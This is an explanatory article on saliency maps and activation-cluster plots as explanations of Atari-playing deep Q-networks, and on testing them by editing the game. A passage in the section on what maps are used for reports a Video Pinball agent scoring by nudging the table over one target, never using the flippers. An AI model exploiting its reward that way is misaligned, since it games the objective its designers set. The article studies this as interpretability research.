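# Saliency maps and activation clusters as explanations of deep Q-networks, and how they fare when the game is altered

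## Deep Q-networks, Atari games and what there is to explain

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the last few frames of a video game as input and estimates the future reward for each action the player can take. The agent, meaning the program that plays, usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DQNs in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and trained them on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The networks received only the pixels, the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of legal actions. They outperformed every earlier learning method on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. The same design worked for all seven games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

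Such an agent learns its strategy through training, which produces a large set of numerical weights but no readable description of the strategy. Researchers have tried to interpret these weights with two kinds of picture. A saliency map colours the parts of the screen that affect the network's output. A cluster plot shows thousands of game situations as points, with those that produce similar activity inside the network placed near each other. Some researchers have inferred strategies from these pictures, for instance that an agent aims the ball at a gap in a wall. Others object that such inferences are subjective and rarely tested, although researchers could test them by altering the game and checking whether the explanation still holds.

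### Rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. At each time step it receives a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and gets a reward *r* and a next state *s′*. In an Atari game, the reward is the change in score. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions.

The agent's aim is to maximise the discounted return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now. The Q-value of an action in a state, *Q(s, a)*, is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The highest achievable Q-values, written *Q\**, obey the Bellman equation:

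$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

That is, the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over whatever the next state may be. With a small number of states one could keep a table of Q-values and correct it entry by entry. Atari screens are far too numerous for a table, so a DQN approximates the Q-values with a network whose weights are θ, and training pushes its output towards this target:

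$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm freezes for a fixed number of updates so that the target *y* doesn't change every time the network does. Each update reduces the squared difference between *y* and the current estimate *Q(s, a; θ)*.

Scores differ hugely between games, so Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training. In Breakout, a DQN trained this way gets the same reward for a brick worth several points as for a brick worth one, so its Q-values do not predict the score on the screen.

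### The network and its memory

A raw Atari frame is a 210 by 160 pixel colour image. A preprocessing step turns it grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 by 84. The network's input is a stack of the last four preprocessed frames. It needs more than one because a single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

The first layers are convolutional, which means that small filters sweep across the image, each responding to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. The 2013 network had two of these layers, followed by a layer of 256 units that combine information from the whole screen. The better-known version, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015, has three convolutional layers and 512 units in the last hidden layer. The output layer has one unit for each legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network gives the Q-values of all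 actions.

During training, the agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and drew a random batch of 32 entries for each update. Consecutive frames are very similar, and drawing at random avoids training on them in sequence. It also weakens the feedback between the agent's current behaviour and its training data. Without replay, an agent that currently favours moving left would train almost entirely on data from the left side of the screen. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the DeepMind team switched replay off.

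The agent sometimes acts at random to learn about actions it does not yet favour. In the 2013 experiments, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and stayed there. The training data still come from the agent's own play, so a sensible arrangement of the board may never appear in them.

### How good the situation is, and how much the action matters

A Q-value mixes two things. The state-value *V(s)* is the return that the agent can expect from the situation as a whole, and the advantage *A(s, a)* is how much better a particular action is than that. The Q-value is their sum:

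$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. For an agent that always takes the best action, the state-value is 5.2 and the advantages are −0.2, −0.1 and 0. If a change to the picture lowers all three Q-values by 3, the state-value falls to 2.2, but the advantages stay the same and so does the agent's choice of action. A pixel can therefore have a large effect on every Q-value without affecting what the agent does.

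*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) built this split into the network. Its dueling network has shared convolutional layers followed by two streams, one for the state-value and one for the advantages, and a final step adds their outputs. The streams were separated because the choice of action hardly matters in many states. In the racing game Enduro, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near, but the state-value is always worth estimating.

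Simply adding the state-value and the advantages leaves the split between them undetermined, because adding 10 to the state-value and subtracting 10 from each advantage gives the same Q-values. Wang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average advantage before adding. This keeps the ranking of the actions, but the value stream then differs from the true state-value by a constant, so the labels on the two streams are approximate.

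DQNs, dueling networks, C51 and QR-DQN are all value-based agents, because they choose actions using estimated returns. C51 and QR-DQN, the two later designs, estimate the whole distribution of possible returns for each action rather than only the average.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) presented A3C, the best-known early actor-critic agent for Atari. Its network outputs a set of action probabilities that sum to one (the policy, or actor) and a state-value (the critic), instead of a DQN's Q-value for each action. The two outputs usually share all the layers below them. A3C has no replay buffer. Many copies of the agent play at the same time, and the variety among them stabilises training, as replay does for a DQN. A2C is a version in which the copies update together, and PPO is a related method that limits how far each update can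 shift the policy.

Several of the most cited tests of saliency maps used actor-critic agents rather than DQNs. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used A2C and described the choice of model as arbitrary because they were interested in the method. Some evidence suggests that the choice can make a difference. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four saliency methods on Breakout, with five agents per training algorithm. DQN and QR-DQN agents had a strong preference for the bricks under all four methods. For PPO and A2C agents, the results depended more on the method, and SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other three did. A finding about A2C is therefore a reason to suspect the same of a DQN, but it still has to be tested on one.

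### Four games

Four games recur in this research. Their rules are in the documentation for the standard Atari software: Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, *Pong*, *Amidar* and *Seaquest*.

- In Breakout the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores for each brick destroyed. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall can bounce around behind it and clear many bricks quickly, and researchers call such a gap a tunnel.
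- In Pong the agent moves the right-hand paddle and the computer moves the left, and each tries to knock the ball past the other. The agent gains a point when it succeeds and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle.
- In Amidar the player moves along the lines of a grid, much as in Pac-Man, and scores for covering each stretch for the first time. Enemies patrol the same lines, and touching one is fatal.
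- In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, picks up divers, and shoots or dodges sharks and enemy submarines. Oxygen runs down steadily, so the submarine has to surface from time to time, and surfacing without a diver aboard costs a life.

### Game state, pixels and interventions

An Atari game keeps its own record of what is going on: where the ball is, which bricks remain, how many lives are left. This record is the game state, and on the console it occupies 128 bytes of memory, which the Gym Library documentation lists as an alternative to the screen image. A DQN of the usual kind gets only the image. (The *s* in the formulas above is, for a DQN, the stack of four frames and not the game state.)

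Atrey and colleagues draw the system as a causal chain. The game state determines the pixels, the network turns the pixels into numbers that determine an action, and a long run of actions makes up the behaviour that people watch. Words like "tunnel" and "enemy" describe the game state, whereas most saliency methods change the pixels. If a researcher blurs the ball out of a frame, the ball is still in the game. The game also could not have drawn the blurred frame, so it is unclear how much the network's output on it means.

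High scores do not show what the network relies on either. The original games are entirely deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen, as the Gym Library documentation warns. Current versions guard against this by adding randomness. In the default version of Breakout, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen.

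Suppose a Breakout agent keeps sending the ball through a tunnel, and the saliency map is bright around the tunnel each time. The agent may be aiming at the tunnel, or it may always send the ball to the same spot and have made the tunnel by doing so. Recordings of ordinary play can't distinguish these explanations, because the ball goes where the tunnel is in every recording. An experimenter can distinguish them by moving the tunnel, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing where the ball goes.

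The standard Atari software gives researchers very little control of this kind. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, therefore rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders so that an experimenter can pause the game, export its state, edit it and resume. In one demonstration, they tested an agent trained with PPO on Breakout by launching the ball at 72 different angles, five degrees apart. The agent coped with most of them, including angles that may never have occurred in its training. It scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no agent could have scored, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. More surprisingly, the agent made no progress after some vertical launches, because it kept the ball going straight up and down off the exact centre of the paddle. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing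 Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar editable copy of Amidar for DQNs.

Editing the game state requires some knowledge of how the game works. The enemies in Amidar appear to follow a fixed timetable of positions, so if an experimenter moves one, it jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step. Tosch and colleagues had to give the enemies new rules of movement before they could test whether an agent avoids them.

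An intervention can also change too much. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention a distortion if it alters pixels but not the game state, and "semantics-preserving" if it alters the game state but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring the Breakout board from left to right. They borrow the term "fat-hand" from causal modelling for an intervention that unintentionally changes other relevant things too. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position. After such a change, it is hard to tell what caused a different response.

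### Three questions an explanation may answer

A saliency map describes one output of the network for one input. Someone has to pick that output, which may be the Q-value of the chosen action, the state-value or an action probability, and the maps for two outputs can differ on the same frame. A cluster plot combines many inputs. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) recorded the 512 hidden activations of a DQN in 120,000 game states and plotted each state as a point using t-SNE, a method that tends to keep near neighbours together. With both methods, a person then looks at the picture and puts the explanation into words.

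Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they are meant to explain a whole policy, a sequence of moves or a single action. Cluster plots of DQNs belong to the first group and saliency maps mainly to the last. A paper's evidence may be about something other than what the paper is meant to explain, so it also helps to distinguish between which pixels matter, what the network represents and why the agent acts as it does.

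In Seaquest, a few pixels indicate whether the submarine has collected a diver, which Zahavy and colleagues note determines whether surfacing refills the oxygen or loses a life. One can test whether those pixels matter to the network by erasing them and seeing whether the Q-values change. It is harder to establish what the network represents. It may have something like a concept of a diver aboard, which would still work if the game drew the indicator elsewhere, or it may respond to a patch of colour at one fixed spot. Both would produce the same saliency map on ordinary screens.

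The saliency map might highlight the diver's pixels even if the submarine surfaces because its oxygen is low or a shark is close below. If those pixels raise every action's Q-value in that frame by the same amount, the map correctly shows that they affect the network's output, but the submarine would have surfaced without them.

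## The case that saliency maps show what a Q-network attends to

A network that plays well from pixels alone must get its information from somewhere on the screen, and researchers who make saliency maps think they can measure where. Because the network is a mathematical function, they can change a pixel and recompute the Q-values, or trace a Q-value back through the layers that produced it. When they write that a network "attends to" an object, they mean that the object's pixels score highly on such a measurement. The main methods measure different things and sometimes produce different maps for the same network.

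### Gradients

A gradient map shows how fast the output changes as each pixel gets brighter or darker. For small changes to the input, a Q-value behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels:

$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{\top}s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

Here *s*₀ is the actual input, and *w* has one entry for each pixel. If a pixel's entry is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.02. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed these maps for image classifiers in 2013. Many papers call them Jacobian maps, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives.

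Wang and colleagues brought the method to Atari with their dueling network and drew a separate map for each of its two streams, state-value and advantage:

$$\left|\nabla_s \hat V(s;\theta)\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left|\nabla_s \hat A\big(s, \arg\max_{a'} \hat A(s,a');\theta\big)\right|$$

The second formula uses the advantage of the network's highest-rated action. The absolute value bars keep the size of each derivative but drop its sign, so the map can't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output.

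Wang and colleagues give two moments in Enduro as examples. When no car was close ahead, the value map marked the road, the score and especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage map was almost empty. When a car was immediately in front, the advantage map marked it. This fits their reason for separating the value and advantage streams. A single map of the Q-value would probably have blurred the two together, because the state-value makes up nearly all of the Q-value. In Seaquest, they measured an average state-value of about 15 for a double DQN (a DQN with a training target that reduces overestimation), but an average gap of only 0.04 between the best and second-best actions. They do not report how often other Enduro frames fit the pattern.

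Zahavy and colleagues made gradient maps for ordinary DQNs and linked them to their cluster plots, so that clicking a point showed the game frame with its map on top. They used the maps mostly to look for faults.

In several games, the gradient maps were bright on the score digits, and Zahavy and colleagues concluded that DQNs base their value estimates partly on these pixels. They suggested that this may be why the agent copes so badly with the second wall in Breakout, which appears when the player clears the first. Only the score on the screen distinguishes the two walls. Each is worth 448 points, for a maximum of 896, but the best networks of the time stopped at around 450. Zahavy and colleagues recommended training an agent that can't see the score, which would test the idea much better than the maps do.

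The other fault was in Seaquest, where their DQN scored about 5,000 points and human experts score about 100,000. Most of the difference comes from divers, because the game awards points for rescuing them only when the submarine surfaces with six aboard. Zahavy and colleagues show three frames in which a diver is available. In one, the map marks the diver and the agent shoots at it, so they describe the diver as "misunderstood as an enemy". In another, the map marks both the diver and an enemy, and in the third it doesn't mark the diver.

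The gradient map shows that the diver's pixels affect the value estimate, but it can't show that the agent mistakes divers for enemies, which is suggested by the shooting. Zahavy and colleagues also had other evidence that the agent had not learned what divers are for. Its value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or aboard, and it never collected more than two.

### Blurring

Greydanus et al. (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the method behind many of the best-known interpretations of saliency maps, though they used A3C agents rather than DQNs. They had started with gradient maps but found them hard to interpret over whole games.

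They blamed this on the gradient, which gives the change to the input that alters the output fastest, whether or not that change could happen in the game. It may be a faint scatter of lighter and darker pixels that no Atari screen would show. Another option is to cover part of the screen with a grey square and see how the output changes, but the square adds an edge and a colour that weren't there before. In their example, a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. Blurring part of the screen removes information about where things are while adding very little.

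To blur the area around the pixel at position (*i*, *j*) in frame *I*ₜ, they compute:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1-M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t,\sigma_A)\odot M(i,j)$$

*A* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and *M* is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that peak at (*i*, *j*) and fall off around it as a bell curve with a variance of 25. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting image is blurred near (*i*, *j*) and unchanged far away, with a smooth mixture in between. If the ball in Pong is at (*i*, *j*), it becomes a smudge whose exact location is uncertain.

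The saliency of the position is half the squared change in the network's outputs:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\rVert^2$$

Here *I*′ is the same sequence of frames with only the current one blurred, and π_u is the logits, the numbers that the network converts into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. They made a second map in the same way for the state-value. Because the score is squared, a position that changes the outputs twice as much gets four times the score. They repeated the measurement at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 positions on an 80 by 80 frame, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen.

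For a DQN, the Q-values can take the place of the logits. The score then counts any change in the Q-values, even one that leaves their order intact, a weakness that the later method SARFA addresses. (RISE and LIME, two other methods that researchers have tried on game-playing agents, also hide parts of the image and record the effect.)

Greydanus and colleagues also explain mathematically why blurring should help. The change in output after a blur approximates the gradient in the direction from the original frame to the blurred one. So their method still measures sensitivity, but only to a kind of change that a person can picture. They offer this as a hypothesis about why their maps are easier to read, and they support it with a visual comparison of the two kinds of map.

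They then watched saliency videos of three agents that played far better than the human baseline, using three episodes of 2,000 frames each.

The Breakout agent dug tunnels, as earlier researchers had seen DQNs do. Greydanus and colleagues expected promising tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, but the far left of the wall was dark in the saliency map at first, lit up within 20 frames and stayed lit for the next 70. They concluded that the agent switches into a "tunneling mode" and remains in it until the tunnel is finished. Atrey and colleagues later tested this interpretation by intervening on the game. The bright region appeared in the map for the state-value, while the trained agent's map for the action probabilities highlighted the ball and the paddle. The maps are therefore better evidence that the agent expects points from the tunnel than that it aims for the tunnel.

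Greydanus and colleagues changed their explanation of how an agent played Pong after seeing its saliency maps. The agent won over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the map marked little except the agent's own paddle, and it didn't mark the ball. After the shot, it marked only the ball. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because the game is deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

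Another possible reason the ball was dark is that the agent had already worked out its path from earlier frames and did not need to see it again. These agents have a memory that carries information from one frame to the next, and the method blurs only the current frame. An ordinary DQN has no memory beyond its four frames, so this explanation may not apply to it.

The Space Invaders agent seemed to be aiming, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it targeted individual aliens or just fired into the group. In the videos, a single alien lit up in the action-probability map before the shot, then in the state-value map as the reward approached. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent tracks individual targets.

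### Objects

A map of pixels still leaves the viewer to decide which object a bright patch belongs to. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, measured the effect of whole objects instead. Their program has a small picture of each type of object in the game and slides it across the screen to find matches. It then paints one object over with the background colour and compares the Q-value of the chosen action with and without it:

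$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here *s*ₒ is the screen without the object. Unlike Wang and colleagues' maps, this measure can be positive or negative. Suppose the Q-value of moving left is 4, and it rises to 6 when a ghost is removed. Then *w* is −2, and the ghost is what Iyer and colleagues call a "bad" object. Removing a "good" object lowers the Q-value.

The method depends on finding the objects. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested object detection on 100 frames from each of five games. Every detection was correct, and the program found 88% to 96% of the objects, depending on the game. In training, they also scaled rewards by the largest reward in the game, instead of reducing them all to 1 or −1, so that the network could distinguish valuable objects from less valuable ones.

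Their main example is Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They compared a double DQN with a version that also received the detected objects as input, using 1,000 states from a human's game. The two networks chose the same action in 98% of the states. In one of the remaining states, a ghost was just to the left of Pac-Man. The human and the version with extra input both chose right, but the ordinary double DQN chose left, towards the ghost. Its object map marked a dot on the left but not the ghost.

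The network's estimate for moving left was about the same whether or not the ghost was on the screen. This explains the mistake more precisely than a bright patch could. The comparison is in effect a small experiment, but it changes only the pixels, not the game state. It can also test only objects that someone has made a template for, so a researcher would miss a cue such as the score display unless they already suspected it.

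### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed it for image classifiers, and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied it to DQNs. The method treats the Q-value of the chosen action as a quantity of "relevance" to divide among the pixels. Each unit *j* in a layer hands its relevance down to the units *i* that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

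$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The contribution *z*ᵢⱼ is usually the activation of unit *i* multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit *j*. For their DQNs, Lapuschkin and colleagues counted only positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1, it passes 4 to the first of these inputs and 2 to the second. No relevance appears or disappears on the way down, so the pixels' shares add up to the output:

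$$\sum_p R_p = Q(s,a)$$

Defenders of relevance propagation say its main advantage is that it divides up the Q-value the network actually produced, whereas a gradient describes how the Q-value would change if the screen changed. The division depends on the rule for sharing relevance, and Lapuschkin and colleagues had to change that rule for the bottom layer because a black pixel has the value 0 and would never receive any relevance. In that layer they shared relevance according to the squared weights alone, regardless of how bright the pixels were.

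Huber, Schiller and André, in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, extended the method to dueling networks, where the Q-value first has to be split between the two streams:

$$R_V = \frac{V^+}{V^+ + A^+}\,Q(s,a), \qquad R_A = \frac{A^+}{V^+ + A^+}\,Q(s,a)$$

*V*⁺ is the output of the value stream, and *A*⁺ is the advantage of the chosen action minus the average advantage, with negative numbers set to zero in both. In the earlier example of three actions with Q-values of 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the value stream receives 5.1 of the best action's 5.2 units of relevance and the advantage stream receives 0.1. Huber and colleagues coloured the two parts red and green so that viewers could tell them apart.

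Huber and colleagues also made the maps sparser. In most of the convolutional layers, each unit passes all its relevance to the input that contributed most. On an Enduro frame, the standard rule marked the cars and the edge of the road, while the sparser rule marked only the cars just ahead, within the area that Wang and colleagues' gradient map had highlighted in similar situations. On a Space Invaders frame, the sparser rule marked the outermost aliens, which are the only ones the agent can hit, and left the shields unmarked. Huber and colleagues suggested that the shields may not be necessary for playing well.

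They wanted sparser maps partly because people prefer explanations that select a few causes. This is a good reason to present sparse maps, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The standard rule marked all the shields on the same Space Invaders frame, so the suggestion about good play depends on which rule one trusts.

Other researchers build attention into the agent. The network computes a weight for each region of the image and multiplies that region's features by it, and the weights can serve as a saliency map. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* both cite *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* as an example. Because these weights are part of the computation, they don't have to be reconstructed afterwards, but a region with a high weight may still have little effect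 on the action.

### What researchers use the maps for

The most practical use of saliency maps is finding out why an agent plays badly. Greydanus and colleagues looked at three games in which their A3C agents never reached human level. In Ms. Pacman, several partly trained agents seemed to track the emptied corridors as a stand-in for Pac-Man's position, and their maps did not mark the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. In Frostbite, a game of leaping between platforms, the map marked the final goal at the top of the screen instead of the next platform. In Enduro, it marked the distant mountains but not the car ahead. The Ms. Pacman case is the most convincing because the map led to a discovery about the game that anyone can confirm without using the map.

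In Breakout, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their DQN sometimes failed to launch a new ball after losing one late in the game. It kept trying to move the paddle right, even though the paddle was already half hidden at the edge of the screen. Relevance on the paddle had fallen to almost zero. Because the paddle couldn't move any further, the screen stayed the same, and the network kept choosing the same action until an occasional random action restarted play. They attributed the failure to a lack of training data from boards with so few bricks left.

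Maps may also expose agents that succeed for the wrong reasons. Greydanus and colleagues put hints about the right move in the corner of the screen, and their maps showed which agents relied on the hints. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a case that arose on its own in Video Pinball, where a DQN scored far above human level. Its relevance maps were bright on a few scoring targets and dark on the flippers. The games themselves showed that the agent never used the flippers. It nudged the table to move the ball back and forth over a target, always gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the game.

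Before settling at that target, the agent moved the ball through another one exactly four times, which earns an extra ball. During these passes the map marked the icons that count them, and after the fourth the relevance moved to the next target. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that a person can notice all this from a single game with its map, but would need to watch many more games without one. That is plausible for the icons, but a record of which buttons the agent pressed would have worked as well for the flippers.

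Finally, researchers use maps to follow learning. Greydanus and colleagues compared agents at intervals of ten million training frames and saw unfocused maps become concentrated on a few objects. Lapuschkin and colleagues put numbers on the process. They trained six DQNs on Breakout for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates, saved a copy after each epoch, and tested every copy on the same recorded frames. For each object they computed its share of the relevance divided by its share of the screen:

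$$r = \frac{R_{\text{obj}}\,/\,R_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{obj}}\,/\,N_{\text{all}}}$$

*R* is the summed relevance and *N* the number of pixels, each measured for the object and for the whole frame. An object that covers 1% of the screen and receives 10% of the relevance has an *r* of 10. The ball gained relevance first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle followed a few epochs later. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after about 40 epochs, when the agents also started trying to dig tunnels, and levelled off at around epoch 80. A smaller network with only one layer after the convolutions returned the ball only about three times in four. It never put much relevance on the tunnel and didn't learn to dig one.

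Gradient maps of the same six networks showed no such change. They never marked the tunnel, and they were brightest beside the ball instead of on it. Lapuschkin and colleagues say they are brightest there because the gradient marks where the ball would have to be to change the Q-value most. They regard the missing tunnel as a failure of gradient maps. However, a tunnel consists of black pixels, which receive relevance only because of the special rule for the bottom layer, so it appears in their own maps partly because they chose that rule.

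## The case that clusters of hidden activations show the policy

Learning an agent's overall strategy from saliency maps would require watching a great many of them, whereas a cluster plot shows hours of play in one picture. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the first well-known plot of a DQN in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015). They let the network play Space Invaders for two hours, recorded the activations of its last hidden layer, and used t-SNE to plot each game state as a point on a plane, coloured by the network's estimate of the state-value.

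As expected, screens that looked alike landed close together. But some neighbouring points came from screens that looked different but had similar values. Mnih and colleagues explained that these screens differed in the orange bunkers that shield the player, which matter little near the end of a level. The network also gave high values to screens full of aliens and to nearly empty ones. Mnih and colleagues concluded that the network had learned that clearing a screen brings a new one full of targets.

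There is a good mathematical reason to look at the last hidden layer. In a standard DQN, only one step separates it from the output, and that step is a weighted sum:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a^{\top}h(s) + b_a$$

Here *h(s)* is the list of 512 activations, and *w*ₐ and *b*ₐ are the learned weights for action *a*. Two states with identical activations therefore have identical Q-values. If the activations are merely close, the Q-values can differ only so much:

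$$|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)| \le \lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert h(s)-h(s')\rVert$$

If the activations in a cluster really are close together, the network values the states in that cluster about equally. But the agent may still act differently in some of them. The gap in value between the best two actions can be tiny, as it was in Seaquest, so a difference in activations too small to see on a plot could change the agent's choice.

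### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE starts from the distances between points in the original space, which here are distances between lists of activations. It turns them into scores for how likely point *j* is to be a neighbour of point *i*, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) set out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\lVert x_k-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

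The width σᵢ is larger where points are sparse and smaller where they are crowded, so that every point has roughly the same number of effective neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm averages the scores for the two directions and rescales them to get *P*ᵢⱼ. It then computes similar scores *Q*ᵢⱼ (unrelated to Q-values) from positions on the plot, and moves the points around to reduce the mismatch:

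$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}, \qquad \text{mismatch} = \sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Placing two close neighbours far apart increases the loss a lot because their *P*ᵢⱼ is large, while getting the distance between two unrelated groups wrong increases it very little. The plot therefore shows which states are neighbours more reliably than it shows how far apart the clusters are.

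### Reading the plots of three games

Zahavy and colleagues applied the method to Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded 120,000 states while a trained DQN played with a small share of random actions. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Then they ran t-SNE for 3,000 iterations with a perplexity of 30.

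They coloured the points by value estimate, time, or hand-coded features such as the ball's position or the number of missing bricks. On a three-dimensional version, they drew arrows from each state to the next. If the agent entered and left a cluster at definite places, they called the cluster an option, the field's term for a skill with its own rules for when to start and stop.

On the Breakout plot, three clusters contain the states in which the agent is carving a tunnel on the left. They differ in whether the ball is heading for the tunnel, on the right, or bouncing back off the bricks. The agent stayed in these clusters until it had finished the tunnel, and every path out ran through a single spot on the plot. Value estimates rose as the tunnel got deeper and peaked when it opened. After that, the agent moved to clusters that differ mainly in whether the ball is above or below the bricks.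 Zahavy and colleagues described this as a two-stage policy of carving the left tunnel and then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible.

Part of this pattern follows from the rules of the game. Destroyed bricks don't come back, and the ball can't normally get above the wall until there is a gap in it. Any agent that opens a tunnel, on purpose or not, moves from one group of states to the other and can't return while that wall lasts. The preference for the left side, though, is evidence about this agent.

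A bug in the emulator sometimes let the ball through before the tunnel was completely open. The states where this happened formed their own cluster, with values as high as those of the other tunnel states. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents how the game works, not only its pixels. But the ball is presumably visible above the bricks in those frames, so the pixels alone may explain the high values.

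The Seaquest plot divides mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine has a diver aboard. With a diver, the agent kept shooting until its oxygen was critically low, then surfaced to refill. This sequence began in either of two regions of the plot, depending on how much oxygen the agent had when it picked up the diver, but both led to the same cluster just before refilling. In another region it surfaced with oxygen to spare, so Zahavy and colleagues judged that it had not learned the skill perfectly. Without a diver, as its oxygen ran down, the agent rose to just below the surface and kept shooting. It had apparently learned not to surface without a diver, even though its saliency maps suggested that it had learned little about what divers are for.

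In Pacman, the clusters follow the number of dots left in the maze, and states in the same cluster share a pattern of dots and a location. The agent collected the four bonus dots in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. Zahavy and colleagues called this a location-based policy that resembles solving a maze, with some avoidance of ghosts. Their histogram shows that the agent reached each bonus dot at very specific times. The Pacman reading is the best supported of the three because the histogram doesn't depend on t-SNE. However, the histogram only describes the agent's route, not how the network chooses it.

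### The semi-aggregated model

Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) admitted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* that reading such a plot takes "an experienced eye". The skills in the original analysis also had no quantitative support. Baram and colleagues therefore automated the process with what they called a semi-aggregated Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard description of a task as a set of states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. Their version replaces the 120,000 states with about twenty clusters, and single actions with skills.

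Each state enters the calculation as three numbers: its two t-SNE coordinates and the DQN's value estimate. The clustering method is a variant of K-means, which picks a number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Ordinary K-means ignores the order of the states, so the agent may seem to flicker between clusters from one moment to the next. Baram and colleagues used a time window to prevent this. They assign state *p* to the cluster whose centre μᵢ is closest to a whole stretch of play:

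$$\sum_{q=p-w}^{p+w}\lVert x_q-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

With a window *w* of 2, the assignment depends on five consecutive states.

A skill is a move from one cluster to another. The agent enters cluster *i*, follows its usual policy for *k* steps and arrives in cluster *j*. Counting these moves in the recorded games gives their probabilities, and adding up the rewards along the way gives *R*ᵢⱼ. The value of a cluster then follows from the Bellman equation:

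$$v(c_i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\left(R_{ij} + \gamma^{k_{ij}}\,v(c_j)\right)$$

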